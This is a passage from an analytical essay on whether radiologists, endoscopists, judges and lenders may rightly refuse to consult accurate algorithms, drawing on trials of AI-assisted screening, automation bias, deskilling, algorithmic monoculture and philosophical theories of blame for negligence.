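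Judges respond to such recommendations. Release rates in the city fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who then offended if she had followed official advice. If so, some of an algorithm's influence doesn't depend on its accuracy.

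### Consulting compared with working alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on whether consulting an AI helps. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

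| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| People with AI, compared with AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |

People did clearly better with the AI than without it, which supports the charge of negligence against someone who refuses to consult it. But when the AI outperformed the people, giving them the final say usually led to worse results than using the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions with 69%. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, the people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and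 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

These results don't justify professionals either ignoring AI or handing decisions over to it. Many participants were students or online workers doing artificial tasks, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also harsh, because the researchers could pick the better one after seeing results that luck may have improved, while a hospital has to choose in advance. In almost all the experiments, the AI made a complete decision and a person then accepted or changed it. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their results were encouraging but too few to be conclusive.

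Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its output, made no significant difference. This counts against one reason for Berz's demand for interpretable programs, namely that explanations help doctors notice mistakes. Explanations may still help a doctor justify her decision to a patient or a court.

In some medical studies, though, people and AI did better together than either did alone. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues as an example. They add that such results usually come from AI systems that make few errors.

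### Screening trials

The MASAI trial directly tested how radiologists performed when they consulted AI in ordinary clinical work. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software marked suspicious places on each scan and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists found more cancers with AI, but some of those tumours may have been harmless, so the increase doesn't prove that they missed fewer harmful ones.

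The final results, published in January 2026, help answer this because they include interval cancers, the ones found between screenings. Women whose scans the radiologists read with AI had 82, and the others had 93. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. They succeeded, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, with a best estimate of 12% lower. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), though the trial wasn't designed to test these differences.

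Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that were detected at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% for those without it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but much of it could come from finding harmless tumours. Even if finding the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI had prevented no interval cancers, the share found at screening would have risen to about 78%. The interval cancer rate is therefore better evidence than these percentages, and it shows that screening with AI was at least not much worse than screening without it, and probably somewhat better.

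The MASAI trial supports a duty to consult a program like this one, but it doesn't show whether radiologists should defer to it, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. The trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so a radiologist who reads scans alone, without the program, gives her patients less protection than women in either group had.

In colonoscopy trials, doctors also found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in more patients when software marked suspicious spots on the live video. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The first trial's gain was mostly in small growths, and neither trial measured whether fewer people went on to develop cancer.

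Consulting an algorithm doesn't always help, even when reading images. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which seeing an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had information about the patient's circumstances. A hospital that wants to know whether a program helps its radiologists needs to test them using it, because the program's score alone doesn't show how well they do with it.

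There is less evidence about machines working alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a form of eye damage, without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the condition. Both figures met the targets set in advance for the American regulator. Where no eye specialist is available, a clinic that refuses such a system may leave its patients unexamined.

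### Doctors and language models

The results may have been so different because a diagnosis from a language model is harder to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can easily check a mark by looking at the spot, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to reason through much of the case again.

Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to work through with their usual reference sources, and randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4 as well, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. According to Sánchez, the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers, at least on these cases. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians asked poor questions or dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first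 impression, but they did not test these explanations.

A newer experiment suggests that how a hospital sets up consultation matters. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases in late 2025 and early 2026. The physicians gave their own diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 with an explanation, and could then revise their own. The researchers randomly varied what they told the physicians about who was responsible for the result.

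| What physicians were told | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the case, with reminders when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. The apparent drop when physicians shared responsibility with the developer could be due to chance. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the cases came from a licensing exam, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it. Liu and Wu also had no group without AI, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.2 helped. Still, how much a doctor gains from the tool may depend on how she uses it, so installing a language model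 without showing doctors how to use it may do little for patients.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than a good program would have, and no patient depended on the answers. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were easily misled, rating 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

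A program can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI.

This doesn't show that they were better off without it. Suppose the radiologist in the screening example finds 85 of 100 cancers alone, and the program misses 10. If the figures from this small experiment applied to her, she would find about 7 of those 10 alone but only 4 when using the program. To make up for that loss, she would have to find at least 81 of the 90 cancers the program flags, up from the 78 she finds alone. That seems achievable with an accurate program. It would be harder with a poor one, which would miss more cancers that she would have found alone and flag fewer that she would have missed.

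Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, could consult a language model on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

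Physicians may also fail to learn from their own patients that a program is wrong. Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't, so the labels were meaningless. The physicians saw the result after each patient, but generally went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

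The reason may be that physicians who follow the labels create evidence that seems to confirm the labels. If a physician gives the drug to 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 10 of the 30 "barely sensitive" ones, she will see about 18 or 19 recoveries in the first group and 11 in the second, even though the drug works equally well in both. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare only the patients who got the drug.

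These experiments weaken the common assurance that a human in charge will catch a program's mistakes, but they do little to justify a professional working alone. In another study that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a program, and nobody concludes that doctors should stop consulting colleagues. A better precaution is to form an opinion before looking at the program's, as the physicians did in Liu and Wu's experiment. That takes more time than starting from the program's marks, and researchers still need to test how well it protects against the bias.

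### Replacing one's reasons or weighing the output with them

A doctor who has seen a program's output has to decide what to do with her own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers two answers from the philosophy of expertise. One, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that when a system is reliably better than the user at some kind of question, its answer should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that mixing a worse judgment into a better one lowers accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was 73% accurate alone, but people using it were only 69% accurate.

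Lange rejects this view because an AI system may not have considered everything the user knows. Since it usually can't explain itself as a human expert would, a doctor who gives up her own reasons gets nothing to put in their place. A record of success may also make users think that the system has already taken their reasons into account. He argues that the output should instead count as a strong reason to be weighed along with the others. In practice, the user should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

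- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than it may seem, because the user defers when none of the conditions holds. Under the third condition, a doctor can rely on her own disagreement only if she has shown that she is about as reliable as the program. The condition about independent reasons covers Meehl's broken leg, and the one about bias covers the minority patients in the screening example.

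The bail study shows how people can misuse such conditions. Most judges who overrode the algorithm probably thought they had an independent reason, and most did worse as a result. Lange correctly describes what an ideal user would do, but a real user needs some way to tell a good reason from a hunch.

In the screening example, the radiologist should recall a patient whom the program flags even if she thinks the scan is clear, unless she has a specific reason not to, such as an old scar in the suspicious place. The program flags 90 ill people and 594 healthy ones. When she reads alone, she misses 15 ill people, and the program also misses at most 10 of those, so it flags at least 5 of them. Even if she would clear all 594 healthy people it flags, the chance of cancer when she disagrees with a flag is at least 5 in 599, or about 1 in 120. Under the Hand formula, recall was worthwhile for anyone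 whose chance was above 1 in 250.

She can more easily justify overriding the program when this leads to another test than when it sends someone home. Of the people she flags when reading alone, 495 are healthy. As long as she would also find at least 2 of the 10 cancers that the program misses, her suspicion about a scan it cleared is enough to justify a recall, even if she can't explain it.

This calculation assumes that she misses as many cancers as the average radiologist and that the program hasn't influenced her reading. If she missed only 10 cancers, they might be the same 10 that the program misses, and her opinion that a flagged scan is clear could then be decisive. An exceptional radiologist has more freedom to disagree with the program, but she needs a long record to show that she is exceptional.

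### Which refusals are hardest to defend

Not consulting a program is hardest to defend when the task is to find something specific, the professional can quickly check what the program has marked, and trials have shown that professionals find more with its help. Screening mammography and colonoscopy are the best examples. The MASAI trial tested one system in one country, so a radiologist whose hospital has bought a different program can ask for evidence about that program. But if good evidence supports using her program for patients like hers, habit and a general fear of being misled are poor reasons to leave it switched off.

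The case against a bail judge who refuses to consult an algorithm is a little weaker. Her task is a narrow prediction, and the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study predicted better than most judges. The pooled experiments also suggest that people usually improve when they consult a better predictor. But nobody has shown as directly as in screening that judges decide better with an algorithm, and a judge who consults one and then follows her hunches may lose much of the benefit. The case is weaker still in sentencing, because sentencing involves much more than prediction.

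In open-ended diagnosis, a doctor who works without a language model has the best excuse. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial did no better with GPT-4 than without it, so a colleague who ignored it can't have been obviously careless. But if trials show that doctors become more accurate by consulting newer models in a particular way, a doctor who refuses to learn that method will be in much the same position as the radiologist.

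Professionals can reasonably override an algorithm when they can name a fact it omits that would change its prediction, or a known weakness in it that applies to the person being assessed. Weaker grounds are enough when the override only leads to a cheap, harmless check. Bail has no such cautious option, because jailing a defendant harms him and releasing him may harm someone else. If staff record their reason for each override at the time, as Berz wants doctors to do, a hospital or court can later count how often each kind of reason was right. It would take years to learn much about any one staff member, but the hospital or court could find out fairly soon which kinds of reason are reliable.

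## What general reliance does to skill and to shared error

A radiologist who leaves her program switched off could accept the evidence from screening trials and still defend her choice. She might argue that if every radiologist used the program on every scan, the profession would forget how to read scans without it, and nobody could tell when it had gone wrong. On her account, her patients run a slightly higher risk today so that later patients will have doctors who can still read scans themselves. This defence works only if general reliance does such damage and refusing the program is a reasonable way to prevent it.

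### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the work. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on precision medicine, describes the usual account of how this happens. Doctors who hand a task to an automated system do it less often themselves, and trainees get fewer chances to repeat it and learn from correction. Eventually the doctors can no longer check the system's output or do the task themselves when the system is down.

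The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres used the software only on some days, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 endoscopists with an average of almost 28 years' experience. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

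The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect how much they find. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

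Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had decades of practice and still did nearly half their colonoscopies without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. Doctors could probably recover from such a lapse of attention faster than from a loss of skill.

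Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After |
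|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. These results don't directly contradict the Polish ones, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same, so the doctors there may have missed mostly small growths.

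The Japanese study more closely matches the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, performed by 53 endoscopists according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection in the rooms without the software did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. This study wasn't randomised either, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill.

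Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal rather than proof. The other two studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among trained endoscopists less likely. None of the three can show what happens to doctors who learn with the software from the start, because even the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies.

Deskilling would also have to be severe to outweigh the benefit of an accurate program. If relying on the program reduced the radiologist's unaided detection by about a fifth, as in Poland, she would find 67 of 100 cancers without it, instead of 85. The program finds 90, so patients would be worse off overall only if it were unavailable for more than about 22% of scans. A greater danger is a program that stays in use while its accuracy falls, because a deskilled radiologist may not notice the decline.

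### Lost expertise

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry that once machines diagnose better than doctors, hospitals will need and train fewer diagnosticians. But developers still need human judgments to train new systems, especially when a new kind of scanner produces images that no existing program has been trained to read. Hospitals also need people who can audit the programs they have.

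Froomkin and colleagues describe how a mistake could then become permanent. Suppose a program regularly misdiagnoses a rare disease as a milder one. Doctors accept the diagnosis, give the treatment for the milder disease and enter both in the patient's record. Developers train the next program on those records, so it repeats the mistake. Since every patient with these symptoms gets the same treatment, the records contain no evidence that another treatment would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues call this reliance on a single mechanised approach a "diagnostic monoculture", and warn that neither the program nor an outside observer would necessarily detect the poor results.

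When doctors generally rely on an algorithm, the chance that a shared error goes unnoticed depends on whether other evidence can reveal it. A cancer that a screening program misses usually causes symptoms later, and a pathologist can examine the tissue. The MASAI researchers therefore didn't need anyone to read scans unaided in order to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The risk is more serious for conditions with no such test, where a doctor's opinion is the only evidence of what the patient had.

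Froomkin and colleagues want the law to require doctors to participate meaningfully in diagnosis alongside the machines. They don't recommend that individual doctors refuse to use them. They accept that their proposal would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both doctors and machines. They also discuss creating a control group, using alternative AI systems, and taxing machine learning to pay for a corps of expert radiologists. They recognise that society's interest in keeping human judgment may conflict with a patient's interest in the best outcome.

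### The same people rejected everywhere

When many institutions use one algorithm, they make the same mistakes about the same people. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. All five lenders would reject only about one person if their mistakes were independent, but 10,000 people if they used the same algorithm. Each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a lender that checked only its own results would not see the problem. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines this effect, which is known as outcome homogenization.

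Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of the people it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

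A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two firms hire from a pool with two strong applicants, Ann and Ben, and many weak ones. Each firm's recruiter puts Ann first 30% of the time, Ben first 30% of the time and a weak applicant first 40% of the time. If the other firm has already hired the recruiter's first choice, the next choice is strong only 20% of the time. The two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The algorithm always puts Ann first but overlooks Ben. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring someone strong.

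| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 53% | 48% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 85% | 50% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Ben then never gets a job, and each firm has a 50% chance instead of the 53% it would have had if both had kept their recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also holds when the algorithm's mistakes are random rather than caused by a blind spot like this one. The firm that hires second has to take the second name on the shared list, when the first name on a fresh list might have been better. They compare this to a committee hiring two people, which may do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh before making its second choice.

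They prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The conditions are that the top name on an independent list is a better choice than the second name on a shared one, and that a firm does better when its competitor ranks candidates less accurately. The proof doesn't show that every more accurate algorithm does harm, and a nearly perfect one would improve hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare could fall in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That is reassuring about average welfare, but an applicant whom every firm rejects could still have a serious complaint.

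The loss of average quality depends on competition, since two firms can't hire the same person. Radiologists don't compete for patients like this, so a shared program doesn't increase the total number of cancers they miss, but it may concentrate the misses in the same patients. If the program misses a woman's tumour this year, it may miss it again at her next screening, or at another hospital where she seeks a second opinion.

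### Whether the benefit to others excuses the refusal

In the screening example, the radiologist reading alone misses five more ill people in every 10,000 than the program would. Those five are missed so that she can keep her skills sharp for other patients, and nobody has asked them whether they are willing.

Medicine sometimes exposes patients to risk for the benefit of later patients. Trainee surgeons operate on people whom a senior surgeon might treat better, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior surgeons. Some patients in clinical trials get the treatment that turns out to be worse. But a supervisor can step in if a trainee gets into difficulty, and researchers generally ask for consent, need an ethics committee's approval and record what happens. The radiologist who leaves her program off without telling anyone provides none of these protections.

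Her refusal may not produce the benefit she has in mind. An auditor can compare human readings with the program's only if both exist for the same scans, so her readings are of little use to an auditor unless the hospital later runs the program on those scans. One radiologist can't preserve a specialty's expertise if all her colleagues rely on the program, and her contribution is hardly needed if many of them still read unaided. Her refusal could make a difference if the number who read unaided is somewhere in between, but she has no way of knowing whether it is.

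She might reply that everyone could say the same, and the skill would then disappear through thousands of individually reasonable decisions. This is a good reason for hospitals, professional bodies and regulators to act together, because they can decide how much unaided skill medicine needs and share the burden of maintaining it fairly. But it doesn't mean she should refuse the program. She is imagining everyone relying on it without thinking, but everyone could instead read each scan first and then consult it. If that would preserve the skill, her own patients needn't go without the program.

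### Cheaper ways to preserve skill

| Measure | What it preserves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each case before seeing the output | Daily practice, and independent judgments for audits | Takes longer, and readers may be less careful if they expect help |
| Unassisted practice on past cases | Skill, with feedback from known outcomes | Takes staff time and can't fully replace hands-on procedures |
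| Audits of unassisted performance | Early warning of a decline | Detect lost skill but don't restore it |
| Several independent models | A second chance for people one model gets wrong | Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes |

The radiologist can start reading images before she sees the program's results without anyone's permission. She gets as much practice as she would by working alone, and her patient benefits from both readings. But she may become careless because she knows the program will check the image too. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A hospital could discourage this by scoring her first readings against later diagnoses.

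Practice on past cases puts no patient at risk and can also serve as an audit. Suppose that each year the radiologist reads a set of old scans that includes 50 cancers. At her usual rate she would find 42 or 43. If her skill fell by a fifth, she would find about 34, a drop large enough to notice, though the test would often miss a smaller decline. Sánchez proposes auditing doctors' unassisted competence and tracking how often they override the program, but says researchers still need to test whether these measures work.

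Where these measures are available, deskilling doesn't justify leaving the program off. If a hospital won't pay for audits or practice sessions, the radiologist has good reason to complain to its managers, but she can still read the scan herself before consulting the program.

Preserving unaided skill is harder in colonoscopy because the software marks the live video. To finish an unaided examination before seeing the marks, an endoscopist would have to go over the bowel twice, which is unpleasant for the patient. Turning the software off on some days is not a clear solution, since detection still fell on those days at the Polish centres. Monitoring may work better. Zhou's unit at Stanford reports each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times, and helps those with low rates to improve.

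An experienced endoscopist who works without the software may have the simpler excuse that it might not help her. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with it. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing the software with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. Zhou thinks supporting that claim would require examining each trial's design, and she cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. But when her own unit tried the software for three months, it saw no improvement and stopped using it.

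For trainees, however, Physicians Practice's *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), a commentary by two advisers to health-care businesses, recommends learning the basic skills before relying on AI. Yet the inexperienced Norwegians gained most from the software, so their patients would lose most if they trained without it. A teaching hospital can reduce that loss by having a supervisor watch for anything the trainee misses, but a trainee shouldn't decide alone to work without the software.

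Refusing to use a shared algorithm is easiest to justify when it helps the people the algorithm would shut out. Suppose one of the five lenders goes back to its own loan officers, who wrongly reject 15% of good applicants instead of 10%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's. The number of good applicants rejected by every lender would fall from 10,000 to 1,500. The officers would also reject some people the algorithm would have accepted, but those people could borrow from the other four lenders. The lender would help today's applicants and bear much of the cost itself in lost business. But a second algorithm that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would leave only 1,000 good applicants without a loan. The lender's best reason for relying on its officers is therefore that no such algorithm is on sale yet.

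## Whether the person who refuses is to blame

The radiologist who leaves an accurate and well-tested program switched off has a much weaker defence than the lender that keeps its loan officers. But even if her refusal is wrong, she may not deserve blame for it. She may honestly believe her patients are better off without the program, and it isn't obvious why anyone should blame her for acting on that belief.

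### Honest beliefs and careless ones

The mathematician W. K. Clifford discussed a belief of this kind in his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship carrying emigrants to sea. He suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, but he reminds himself how many storms it has survived, and by the time it sails he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. He added that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

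The shipowner suppressed his doubts, but many negligent people never have any. Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* gives the example of a teacher who fails to count her pupils properly on a trip to the beach and leaves one stranded as the tide comes in. She never decided to risk a child's life. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that most people won't accept "I just didn't think" as an excuse, but it is hard to say what they are blaming someone for if that person made no bad choice. *The Innocence of Negligence* argues that there is nothing to blame such people for. On this view, negligence law is really a form of strict liability, which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault.

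The radiologist knows that the program is off, because she chose to leave it off, but she may not know that this puts her patients at risk. She therefore resembles the shipowner more than the teacher, and any fault probably lies in how she came to think that working alone was safe.

### Tracing blame back to a knowing wrong

In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that something she does later is wrong. A radiologist performs one if she throws away a trial report without reading it. But a benighting act can be innocent. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick 2008) describes a doctor who ought to have known about a side effect because a medical journal had reported it in a supplement, but who didn't know because her nurse had accidentally thrown the supplement away.

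Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman used this idea to argue that people deserve blame far less often than we think. Their argument applies to the radiologist roughly as follows.

1. If she acts wrongly out of ignorance, she is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. She is to blame for the ignorance only if she is to blame for some earlier act or omission that caused it, such as not reading the trial.
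3. She is to blame for not reading the trial only if she knew at the time that she ought to read it, or if she is to blame for not knowing that.
4. Therefore, if she is to blame at all, she must at some point have done something while knowing that it was wrong.

The argument covers ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. It also counts people as knowingly doing wrong only if they believe they have better reason to act otherwise. If the radiologist thought she had some reason to read the trial but better reason to go home and rest, she did not knowingly do wrong, even if she was mistaken about which reason was better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Zimmerman thought that wrongs done in ignorance very rarely begin with a knowing wrong. Rosen argued in 2004 that we can't know enough about anyone's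 mind to tell whether a particular wrong began that way, so we should suspend judgment about blame.

The last step of Rosen's argument is the easiest to dispute. FitzPatrick says he often eats another bowl of ice cream while knowing perfectly well that he shouldn't. Feeling guilty while acting is good evidence, though not proof, that someone knows better.

The argument is also less worrying when applied to professionals than to most people. A radiologist knows that keeping up with her field is part of her job. If she skips a talk on the program's trial results to get home early, knowing she should go, then even Rosen and Zimmerman can blame her for what she doesn't know. Still, no doctor can read everything, and she may have missed the talk because she sensibly judged that something else was more urgent, in which case she did not knowingly do wrong.

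### Blame without a knowing wrong

FitzPatrick thinks people can be to blame even if they never knowingly did wrong. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his business methods are acceptable. Potter has a good education and has lived for years beside people who disagree with him, but he dismisses their views without thinking. FitzPatrick blames him because he had the ability and opportunity to learn better, and it was his own vices, including arrogance, laziness and overconfidence, that stopped him. It was therefore reasonable to expect more of him.

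The philosopher Neil Levy replies that this expectation isn't reasonable. Potter thinks the challenges to his views are worthless, so he sees no reason to examine them. But FitzPatrick points out that Potter would never rely on a single firm with a vested interest for his stock market analysis, so he already accepts the standard that he fails to apply to his moral views. This is a good answer to Levy, and it applies even better to the radiologist. She wouldn't inject patients with a new contrast dye just because its manufacturer felt sure it was safe, so she already has reason to distrust her own untested confidence.

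George Sher goes further in his 2009 book *Who Knew?*, arguing that people can be to blame without any vice. In one of his examples, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A dispute keeps her at the school for several hours, and she forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. She isn't callous, and she forgot partly because she was concerned for her children. Sher still thinks she is to blame, because she should and could have remembered, and her failure came from the attitudes and habits of mind that make her who she is. Critics object that a lapse can come from someone's psychology without showing anything bad about her.

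Raz (2010), in *Responsibility and the Negligence Standard*, uses negligence to explain responsibility in general. As Greenberg describes his theory, everyone has a "domain of secure competence", a range of things they can do reliably and without much effort. If someone's ability to act on reasons fails within that domain, she is still responsible for the result. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front is responsible for the crash, unless something like dementia had made remembering exceptionally hard for him. Raz thinks that being held responsible also has value for people, because their self-respect depends partly on what they can do competently. A radiologist who denied responsibility for her mistakes in choosing tools would give up part of her claim to be good at her job.

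Responsibility in Raz's sense is only a precondition of blame. Greenberg argues that Raz's theory, like Hart's, can't explain when a lapse reflects badly enough on someone for her to deserve blame. He would also require that the lapse show ill will or too little good will. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert, think a person deserves blame when her act shows that she cares too little about other people's interests, even if she doesn't think the act is wrong. On this view, an ancient slaveholder who beat a slave was to blame even if she had never questioned slavery, because the beating showed contempt for him.

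Even people who accept that negligence is blameworthy usually rank it well below malice. In *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, Shiffrin (2016) argues that this ranking is too rigid and severe, that negligence can be a serious moral and political wrong, and that being careful is a significant virtue. The screening example gives her view some support, because if a radiologist's habit means that five more ill people in every 10,000 go undetected, that is not a small matter even though the radiologist meant no harm.

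### Four radiologists who refuse

Suppose four radiologists each leave a program off and miss a cancer that it would have found. The first knows the figures and doesn't care. The second has never looked at the evidence. The third has looked at it and reasonably doubts it. The fourth accepts the evidence about radiologists in general but believes she is an exception. The table applies the main theories to all four.

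| Is she to blame? | Rosen and Zimmerman | FitzPatrick | Harman and Talbert | Sher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and doesn't care | Only if she thinks she is doing wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never looked | Only if the ignorance began with a knowing wrong | Yes, if a vice such as laziness explains it | Only if it shows too little concern | Yes, if she should and could have known |
| Reasonably doubts | No | No | No | No |
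| Thinks she is an exception | Only if the ignorance began with a knowing wrong | Yes, if overconfidence explains it | Probably not, if she cares about her patients | Yes, if she should and could have known |

Raz would probably hold all four responsible, since a competent radiologist can weigh the evidence for a tool. The doubter could still escape blame because she has a good justification.

Suppose a radiologist accepts that the program would find more cancers but leaves it off because its marks annoy her. Lawyers and philosophers usually call this recklessness, which means consciously taking a risk without a good enough reason. Calling her negligent is also accurate, because she fails to take reasonable care, but it is too mild.

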